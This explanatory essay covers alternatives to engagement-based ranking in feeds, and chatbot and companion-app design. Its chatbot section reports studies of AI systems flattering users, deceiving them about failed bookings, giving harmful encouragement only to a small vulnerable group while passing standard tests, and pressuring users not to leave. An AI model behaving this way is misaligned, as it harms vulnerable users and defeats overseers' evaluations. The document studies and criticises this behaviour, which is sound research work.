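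Personalisation can also be acceptable. If the ministry sends an extra reminder to people over 65 because flu is more dangerous for them, it can state that reason in the message and most recipients will understand. If it uses browsing records to find anxious people and frightens them late at night, it fails the last condition, even though the vaccine is just as good for them.

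## Replacing engagement as the objective, and what it costs

Giving up engagement ranking is harder than refusing a sponsor's money, because the platform still has to decide which post comes first. Chronological order is the simplest substitute, but it is expensive for the platform and not clearly better for users. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. In Meta's 2020 experiment, chronological feeds raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds in these comparisons already used quality signals, so the figures don't show that ranking by engagement alone keeps bad material out.

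Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected this evidence after a day-long workshop whose 18 participants represented seven large platforms and several research institutions. They note that a company sets objectives at four levels: the formula that ranks posts, the metrics used to decide after a week or two whether to launch a change, the targets a team has to meet over 6 to 12 months, and the goals of the whole company. Changing only the formula achieves little, because if a team adds survey answers to it but still launches whatever gets the most clicks in a fortnight, the ranking will gradually go back to favouring clicks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a follow-up to *Better Feeds*, reports that staff targets and rewards often depend on engagement.

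### Adding quality and harm signals

The easiest change is to keep the engagement score and add a quality signal to it, which rates a post as, for example, clickbait, spam or useful advice, regardless of who sees it. The company pays people to label a sample of posts, trains a classifier on the labels and uses it to rate the rest.

In the earlier example, where a reply was worth 13.5 points, the road tax post beat the puncture guide by 43.5 to 29.5. Suppose a classifier rates the guide 0.9 for quality and the road tax post 0.2. Any weight above 20 on quality ranks the guide first again, because 20 × 0.7 equals the 14-point gap.

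Using quality signals can increase engagement in the long run, even if it reduces it at first. Facebook removed many of these signals for a random group of users, and after a month that group saw about 0.4% more posts than everyone else. After two years the group was less active. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time in the three weeks after it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, but by three months watch time had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. A team that judged either change after three or four weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that it is hard to convince colleagues that a change that hurts their current figures will be good in two years.

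Classifiers make mistakes, and the company decides what counts as quality, so a user who on reflection still enjoys tabloid gossip gets less of it. The company can rely less on its own taste by favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically diverse support tended to be much better than comments that appealed to one side. Bridging is less useful for ranking posts that don't divide people, such as a Portuguese lesson.

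### Training the ranking on survey answers

A platform can ask users what they think of a post. It shows a question such as "Was this video worth your time?" after a small random sample of posts, trains a model on the answers, and uses the model to predict how each user would answer about each candidate post. This is the same technique as predicting a click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

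The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. They can still help on average. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, using predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, describe the whole process at Meta. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries to a question about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They then trained a model to estimate p, the chance of a positive answer, and adjusted each video's score:

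- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the size of the penalty.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

With β at 0.5, a video with p = 0.18 loses 0.1 points. The team set the lower threshold so that about 60% of demoted videos would be ones the user didn't want to return for and the other 40% or so would be demoted by mistake.

In a 14-day A/B test reported by Bakhshi and colleagues, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 and sessions per user rose by 0.030. They label these figures both as percentage changes and as percentage points, but the gain in sessions is tiny either way. They acknowledge that two weeks can't establish longer-run value for users.

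Adding answers to their question improved the accuracy of next-day return forecasts from 78% to 83%, while adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve it. Their question is therefore useful to a company that wants people to come back. It is less useful as a measure of utility, because Ben could truthfully say that he is very likely to return for betting tips and still wish he wouldn't.

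Two papers on short-video trials treat longer viewing as a sign of satisfaction, which is the assumption a survey should test. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a survey-trained ranking improved questionnaire answers and lengthened visits. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects for bias in satisfaction data and reports gains in return visits, viewing and likes. Both trials lasted only seven days.

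#### People who don't answer, and answers that flatter

Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users receive a survey. Of the heavy users, 10% answer and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the light users, 2% answer and 40% of those are satisfied. The raw result is 88 satisfied people out of 120, or 73%. If the company weights each answer by the inverse of that group's response rate, the result falls to 60%. Bakhshi and colleagues made this kind of correction using age, region, activity and time on the platform. It works only if people who answer resemble those who don't in every other relevant way. If users who regret their time on the platform close the survey without answering, weighting by age won't correct for their missing answers.

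Paying readers may help get surveys answered. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building the news recommender POPROX, values surveys partly because they reveal what "passive" readers think. The POPROX team cut its surveys to one question per topic and was still investigating whether it needed to pay readers to answer.

Survey wording also changes the answers. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube has offered choices up to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. People also respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company that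 picks a question for the answers it produces is using the survey to justify its own view of quality.

Aspirational answers, such as a generous rating for a worthy documentary, are harder to correct. People are less likely to answer this way when asked about one item right after viewing it than when asked what they generally like. Asking the next day whether they regret watching it provides a second measure.

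### Ranking for retention, and finding out what people like

A platform could skip the surveys and rank posts for retention, meaning whether people are still using the platform months later. To do this directly, it would need to know how much each like, reply or minute spent contributes to retention. Workshop participants considered this an unsolved statistical problem. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary records mix the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it. As a shortcut, platforms give more weight to actions that take effort, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment. Retention also has the faults described earlier, since people return out of habit or because their friends are there.

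Engagement ranking can also fail to discover what someone would love. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model an app that shows two items at a time. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. If one person in ten is a fan, niche items are worth 9 to that person. Users' choices are partly random, and they can pick neither item.

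When the app shows two popular items, people choose one of them 84.5% of the time. When it replaces one with a niche item, fans of that item almost always choose something, but everyone else does so only 75.5% of the time. Average engagement falls to 78%, while average utility per visit rises from 1.86 to 2.17. If fans are rare enough, an app that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never identifies the fans.

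Besbes and colleagues propose starting everyone on a mixture. After each choice, the app updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be a fan. It switches to popular items only if that estimate falls below its starting level. The app never measures utility. This table compares this policy with one that shows only popular items, in the case where fans are very rare. The discount factor again sets how much later visits count.

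| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Most people need the mixture only briefly, so a company that values long-term results loses almost nothing by showing it. In simulations with less simplified assumptions, a simpler version that shows the mixture for a fixed period and then customises gave similar results in many cases.

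The model assumes that people choose what is good for them, apart from random noise, and that their tastes don't change. Without those assumptions, exploration can find a person's weaknesses as easily as their interests, and the app would classify betting tips as one of Ben's interests.

A Chinese short-video platform unintentionally increased late-night use by telling people to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos with that message. For a random 10% of users, the platform gave these videos a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The study followed 200,000 users with and without the bonus. During the campaign week, treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and their engagement stayed higher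 for weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content. The campaign produced the clicks that revealed this, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. On their account, the platform learned existing tastes rather than creating new ones, and matched videos to viewers better. But they infer those tastes from behaviour, and the campaign was meant to get people to sleep.

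#### Why a longer horizon is not enough

A longer horizon reduces the incentive to show clickbait, which drives people away over time, but increases the incentive to give users new tastes. An invented example shows both effects. Clickbait gets 5 clicks on the first day and 1 on each later day. Repair guides get 3 every day. Angry posts get 1 on the first day and 4 on each later day, because people acquire a taste for them. The table gives the average clicks per day, with later days discounted by γ.

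| Discount factor (γ) | Clickbait | Repair guides | Angry posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **4.2** | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | **3.0** | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | **3.7** |

The guides win only when γ is between 0.5 and about 0.67. A real team wouldn't know where that range was, and with slightly different numbers the range wouldn't exist. Replacing clicks with survey answers doesn't solve the problem, because a long-horizon system could also raise future satisfaction by making people easier to please. A team that lengthens the horizon therefore needs a separate check on how its users are changing.

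### Letting users say what they want

Users can give instructions directly by muting a topic, asking for less of something or choosing a different feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats these instructions as the best evidence of what people want in the long run, ahead of the accounts they follow, survey answers and predictions from surveys.

Few people use them. In the interview with Hendrix, Jonathan Stray, who helped to organise the workshop, put the figure at 1% or 2% of users. An internal Meta document from 2021 shows how much the default matters. When people had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Both figures partly reflect inertia, so neither cleanly measures what users wanted.

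Controls work better when they are part of the feed. Facebook trained a model on clicks of the small "X" that removes a post, and used the model in ranking. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. However, groups of users can attack an opponent by coordinating to dismiss or report the opponent's posts, so some platforms limit how much any one person's signals count.

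#### Feeds built from an interview

People who do want a different feed may struggle to describe it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people first wrote a short description of a feed they would like. Some then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kind of posts that would help or annoy them. The others filled in a structured form that asked about similar things. A language model used each person's two descriptions to build feeds from a stock of Bluesky posts, and participants compared the feeds.

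| Second description | Preferred the new feed | Neutral | Preferred the original feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their original feeds. The interview seems to have helped by covering things people forgot to mention, such as adverts and self-promotion. It also made them pickier, since interviewed participants rated even their original feeds lower than the other group did.

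More detail didn't always improve the feeds. Some participants found their interview feeds repetitive, and very specific requests could rule out so many posts that only poor matches remained. Popowski and colleagues paid people $11 for about 40 minutes and showed them the top twenty posts from each feed once, so the study doesn't show how many would complete the interview unpaid or still like the feed a month later.

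#### Asking while people scroll

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that asks people for their preferences as they watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, the extension might offer to show fewer of them. It then steers YouTube's algorithm by simulating likes and other behaviour, and also adds or removes videos itself.

In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page and start the changes themselves. Videos matching what people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of watch time for Compass users, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% for the other group. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where one participant forgot the system existed.

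These numbers are only suggestive because the study had just 15 participants from a university, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. Participants mostly asked for topics and rarely mentioned pace or compulsive use. Ben, for example, might ask such a system for more football but not ask it to stop at eleven.

### Penalising changes in preference

Unlike these methods, a penalty directly stops a system from gaining by changing what its users want. It subtracts from the objective an amount that grows as people's preferences move away from a baseline. In the example with γ at 0.9, angry posts beat repair guides by 0.7 clicks a day, so a daily penalty of more than 0.7 clicks on the acquired taste for angry posts would put the guides first.

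The penalty is difficult to apply because the platform needs repeated tests with a common set of posts, as described earlier, and a forecast of how each ranking would change the results. The supporting evidence comes from Carroll and colleagues' simulation, in which the penalty reduced a long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%. The penalty also discourages welcome changes, such as Ana's new love of jazz. Until forecasts improve, a team would do better to use preference shifts as a reason to halt and investigate than to build them into the score.

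### What the platform stands to lose

If a platform earned £10 billion a year from advertising, in proportion to viewing time, a 0.5% drop in viewing time lasting three weeks would cost it about £2.9 million. A 20% drop, like the one Facebook had with chronological feeds, would cost £2 billion a year. Improving the ranking is therefore far cheaper than abandoning it, although income doesn't follow viewing time exactly.

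Users can also lose out if a platform puts too much weight on lasting value. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models people who choose partly by an item's lasting value and partly by its immediate appeal. Suppose Daniel gives value a weight of 0.4 and appeal a weight of 0.6, and a rival app offers him gossip.

| Option | Lasting value | Appeal | Daniel's choice score |
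|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Gossip on the rival app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Lively history video | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |

If the platform recommends the documentary, Daniel leaves for the gossip and gets a value of 1. If it recommends the history video, he stays and gets 6. The best recommendation is the one that leaves him best off after he chooses. To find it, the platform has to separate value from appeal. Anwar and colleagues do this by assuming that people's ratings are more reflective than their choices. They tested the method only in simulations, some using film ratings.

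Measuring broad outcomes such as wellbeing also requires large surveys, because the effects are small. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move these outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes roughly 16 ÷ 0.05² = 6,400 answers in each group. If 5% of people respond, the company has to ask 128,000 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 would need 25 times as many. A small service can't do this, and would learn more from interviews and narrow questions, such as whether people had received unwanted messages.

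### A minimum test plan

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* asks platforms to keep a group of users on the old design for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent auditor check them. It also asks them to disclose their ranking weights, how they measure long-term value and how they judge the teams that design the ranking. Four of its contributors also wrote the workshop paper, so neither document is independent support for the other. Their case for long tests is still strong, given what happened at Facebook and YouTube. The institute reports that most platforms don't run such comparisons for longer than a quarter, and that large comparisons can be difficult for small platforms.

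The plan below is a minimum for a platform with enough users to run one.

| Stage | What to measure | What should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | How well the model predicts the answers of people it wasn't trained on; what users click on and ask for in a common set of posts; which changes in themselves they would welcome | The model is no better than the old ranking at finding posts people say they want, or is much worse for one group |
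| First four weeks | Satisfaction after visits, next-day regret, planned and actual time, number of visits, late-night use, reports and dismissals | Time rises while satisfaction falls or regret grows, or harm increases among the most exposed users |
| Three to twelve months | The same measures against the old design, the common set again, and an outside survey of regret | Regret or loss of control is higher than under the old design, or people have moved towards something they said they didn't want |
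| After the test | The common set some weeks after both groups return to the same ranking | An unwanted change persists |

The team should write down its stopping rules before it sees any results, including how large a fall in satisfaction would end the test. If it tries twenty rankings and keeps the best, luck will have inflated that ranking's score. To avoid this, it can choose the best ranking using half of the data and measure the gain in the other half.

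The test and comparison groups also need separate models where possible. If they share one, what it learns from the test group can change the comparison group's feed, which will shrink the difference between the groups. The sleep campaign is a reason to keep measuring after a temporary change ends, since the system may have learned from the change.

The team should continue a launch despite a small early fall in viewing time, such as 0.5%, if satisfaction rises and regret falls, and see whether visits recover. It should stop if viewing time rises by 4% but more people say they stayed longer than they wanted, even if revenue is up and the average user is still satisfied. Some results will be less clear. Daniel, for example, might be satisfied and free of regret but much angrier than he said in January that he wanted to be. The team should then pause the rollout, show people like him their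 earlier answers and let them choose between the two feeds.

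## Applying the tests to chatbots and companion apps

A recommender can only choose among existing items, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies, so a company that trains one on users' reactions isn't limited to the most engaging item available. The choice of objective is otherwise the same: the company can aim for replies that users would value on reflection, that keep them talking, or that persuade them of something. It also relies on similar proxies, and a thumbs-up on a reply has much the same faults as a like.

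### How training on approval rewards flattery

Developers usually refine a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions the company considers in its reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company also decides how much weight each signal gets.

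Suppose Daniel asks whether he should leave his job to open a bicycle shop. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score for being correct and helpful | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval has a weight of 0.25 | **0.925** | 0.825 |
| Total if approval has a weight of 1 | 1.3 | **1.5** |

Once the weight on approval passes 0.5, training favours flattery, although the flattering reply is still the less helpful one.

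Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

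OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the shift worse. This explanation fits the example, but it was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the launch, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check because it also counted thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to collect them should do well on that measure whether or not its advice is good.

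OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of flattery, but it would do less for someone who comes to depend on flattery and remains satisfied with it.

### Flattery aimed at the few people it works on

OpenAI caught the problem within days, partly because the update changed replies for users in general. Training on approval could also produce behaviour that most users never see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They retrained the chatbot after each round of conversations.

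| Simulated conversation | Behaviour that training rewarded |
|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encouraging it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Saying that the booking succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leaving out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreeing strongly, even with extreme views |

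In the first version of the experiment, every user rated these replies highly. The researchers then made the conversations about drugs more realistic by having only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model gave these users harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

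To see why, suppose the 2% rate harmful encouragement 0.9 and sound advice 0.3, while the other 98% rate them 0.1 and 0.8. The average rating is 0.790 if everyone gets sound advice, 0.116 if everyone gets encouragement, and 0.802 if each group gets the reply it prefers. As with Ana and Ben's feeds, personalising can only raise the number that the system maximises.

The behaviour was hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. It was also hard to remove. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but with the failed bookings it led to a subtler deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking people out of their trips,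 for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, including the vulnerable group, so their study can't measure how many real people would reward harmful advice. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify such a group even when it is small. This result didn't require a long-horizon system, since each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

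### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Companion apps offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character, such as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they usually earn more when people use them for longer. Unlike people scrolling a feed, their users sometimes say goodbye, which lets the software detect exactly when they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and in more than half of some of the longest.

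The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or some other pressure to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellbeing service run by a public benefit corporation. None of its replies used such pressure, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without it.

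The audit doesn't show that the other companies planned these replies. Some of the apps host characters written by users, and a model playing a clingy character might produce a clingy goodbye without any instruction from the company. As with a persuasion objective, proof of intent would have to come from the companies' own documents.

To measure the effect of the replies, De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults talk to a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

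| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (wording differed between experiments) | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaining of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
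| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every form of pressure kept people longer, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity explained much of the response to "one more thing", and anger led people to send more messages under all five tactics. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied after being pressed to stay. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite about it. Time spent after a goodbye is therefore a particularly poor sign of user utility.

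The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but in this experiment the most effective reply added only 82 seconds. The participants were also paid, and had first used the chatbot a quarter of an hour earlier. The last column matters more for what companies will do, because the most effective reply made people no more likely to want to quit than a neutral one. A company therefore can't count on learning from complaints or lost customers that something is wrong.

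Longer relationships may make leaving harder. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that a character who seems distressed draws on people's wish to look after others. Leaving then means abandoning somebody who seems to need them, as well as giving up a source of comfort. If this is right, the tactics will work better on people who are more attached, but nobody has yet tested that. Guilt explained none of the effect in the experiment, but 15 minutes is a short time to form a bond.

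In the September 2026 study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. Most shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed people into continuing, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One produced a suicide threat when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker propose the term "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" for designs that exploit users' impulse to build and look after relationships, at their expense. They recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so the study shows that these things happen to users but not how often.

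General-purpose chatbots can take on the same role. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, allowing for how far into the conversation the message came.

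This is a correlation, so romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both write romantic messages and stay longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, so some of these exchanges began with the user. All 19 people had come forward because something had gone wrong, and happier users might show a different pattern.

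### Are companion apps habit-forming?

A randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that companion apps hook most people who try them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey said they had carried on after the trial, compared with 40 of 65 in the games group. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health.

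In the goodbye audit, 31% of Replika's replies pressed the user to stay. The two results are compatible, because a reply that keeps someone in the app for another minute may not bring them back next month. Wordle is also a demanding comparison, because it offers a new puzzle every day and many people play it out of habit.

The trial is less informative about people who seek out a companion for themselves. The researchers paid participants, and a few could have become heavily attached without changing the average much. Six of the 65 said they were still using the chatbot. Participants with more signs of psychological vulnerability did not report larger effects on their social lives, which is mildly reassuring, but the chatbot group included only 31 of them.

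Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use the app Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so later too, and this sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. The indirect association through sustained use was −0.03, meaning that early use one standard deviation higher corresponded to later wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower. The researchers found no significant direct association between early use and later wellbeing.

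The survey study suggests that chatbots displace time with other people, because heavier users at the second survey spent less time with others in person. But the study measured time with others only in that second survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they already had less company. By then, 63% of the original participants were also missing, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that. The trial is better evidence about cause, while this study is better evidence about the people who use companions in ordinary life. Together they make a large average harm look unlikely, but a minority could still be seriously harmed.

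Some people also benefit. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, but in another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day helped more. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it, and one said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through". Participants described both comfort and dependency, and often kept using the chatbot despite their worries. For these users, a long session may mean that the chatbot is good, that it is hard to leave, or that nobody else is available.

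### What developers say and what outsiders can check

According to Moore and colleagues, chatbot providers often say they don't optimise for time spent on their products. In spring 2025, OpenAI described aims closer to user utility. It promised to give weight to long-term satisfaction and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also pointed to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

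The A/B tests that OpenAI described compared usage patterns as well as ratings. If a company keeps whichever version people use more, time spent can shape the product even if no reward signal in training measures it. A company's denial that it optimizes for time spent therefore means little unless it covers launch tests and staff targets as well as training.

Makers of companion apps advertise comfort and better wellbeing, and outsiders can compare those promises with the design. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded scripted visits to five companion apps, before and after paying, and returned after 4 and 25 hours away. Three of the apps gave a daily reward for opening them, and one, Linky, included slot-machine games. Some sent messages expressing worry after an absence, and most expressed sadness or asked for an explanation when the researchers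 said they would delete the app. These findings date from November 2025 and cover only the first days of use, but anyone with a phone can repeat the method.

| Question | What outsiders can do | What the company would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the app let people leave? | Send scripted goodbyes and classify the replies | The model's instructions and figures for real goodbyes |
| Does training reward flattery? | Ask the same question while expressing different opinions | The reward signals and their weights |
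| Does the app treat vulnerable people differently? | Compare accounts with different invented histories | Replies to the kinds of conversation used in training |
| Does the company optimise for time? | Count rewards, reminders and obstacles to leaving | Launch criteria, staff targets and test results |

The third check is the hardest for outsiders to do. Williams and colleagues point out that harmful replies may appear only in conversations like those used in training, which only the developer has.

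### A companion app whose sessions get longer

Suppose a companion app releases an update that improves its characters' memory and changes how they reply to goodbyes. The average conversation grows from 20 minutes to 26. The company has kept a random group of users on the old version, and equal numbers in both groups still open the app, so the increase doesn't come from casual users leaving.

The team first splits conversations at the goodbye, if they contain one. It also asks people the next day, outside the chat, whether they wish they had stopped sooner. All these figures are invented.

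| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes before the first goodbye | 19 | 20 |
| Minutes after it | 1 | 6 |
| Average rating given in the chat, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Wished the next day that they had stopped sooner | 10% | 24% |

Five of the six extra minutes came after people had tried to leave, and regret more than doubled. The higher rating is weak evidence in the update's favour, because people gave it to a character that had just told them how much it would miss them. For the many conversations that contain no goodbye, the team can instead compare how long people planned to stay with how long they stayed.

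Next, the team needs to test the two changes separately, which it can do by giving one random group only the better memory and another only the new goodbyes. If the memory adds a minute without adding regret, it is worth keeping.

The averages could still hide a serious problem. If 2% of users went from one hour a day to three, the average would rise by only 2.4 minutes. The team should look separately at the heaviest users and at those who said at the start that they had few people to talk to. Suppose Chloe has just moved to a new city and talks to her companion for three hours a night. It may be the best company she can find for now, or she may be turning down invitations because the character sounds hurt whenever she leaves. To find out which is more common, the team can ask people like her in both groups how often they see friends, and repeat the question for several months.

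Given these results, the company should restore the plain goodbyes at once, keep the better memory and continue the comparison. It could reasonably keep the whole update if most of the extra time had come before the goodbye, regret had stayed at 10%, and the heaviest users still saw their friends as often as before.

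## What courts and regulators demand of engagement-based design

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law that requires platforms to serve their users' considered wishes. A company may rank posts to keep people scrolling, but it risks liability if the design injures someone or if the company misleads the public about the harm. In the European Union, a large platform also breaks the law if it fails to look for and reduce the risk of such harm.

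### The Los Angeles verdict

A young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued several platforms, saying she had become addicted to them as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. On 25 March 2026 a jury found that both companies had harmed her, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). It awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment.

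Her lawyers focused on features the companies had built, such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user moves down the page. A claim that particular videos had harmed her would probably have failed, because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post.

To find a company negligent under California law, jurors have to decide that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a "substantial factor" in the harm, though not necessarily the only or main cause. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The jury did not have to decide whether Instagram harms the average teenager, so its verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments and is poor evidence about anyone except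 the plaintiff.

In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so the result isn't final. The $6 million award is tiny for companies of this size, but many other people have brought similar claims. A thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion.

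### New Mexico, and a trial that ended in a settlement

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health. The state brought the case under consumer protection law, so it depended largely on what Meta had told the public. On 6 August a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The second sum was for a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole, and will fund state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*).

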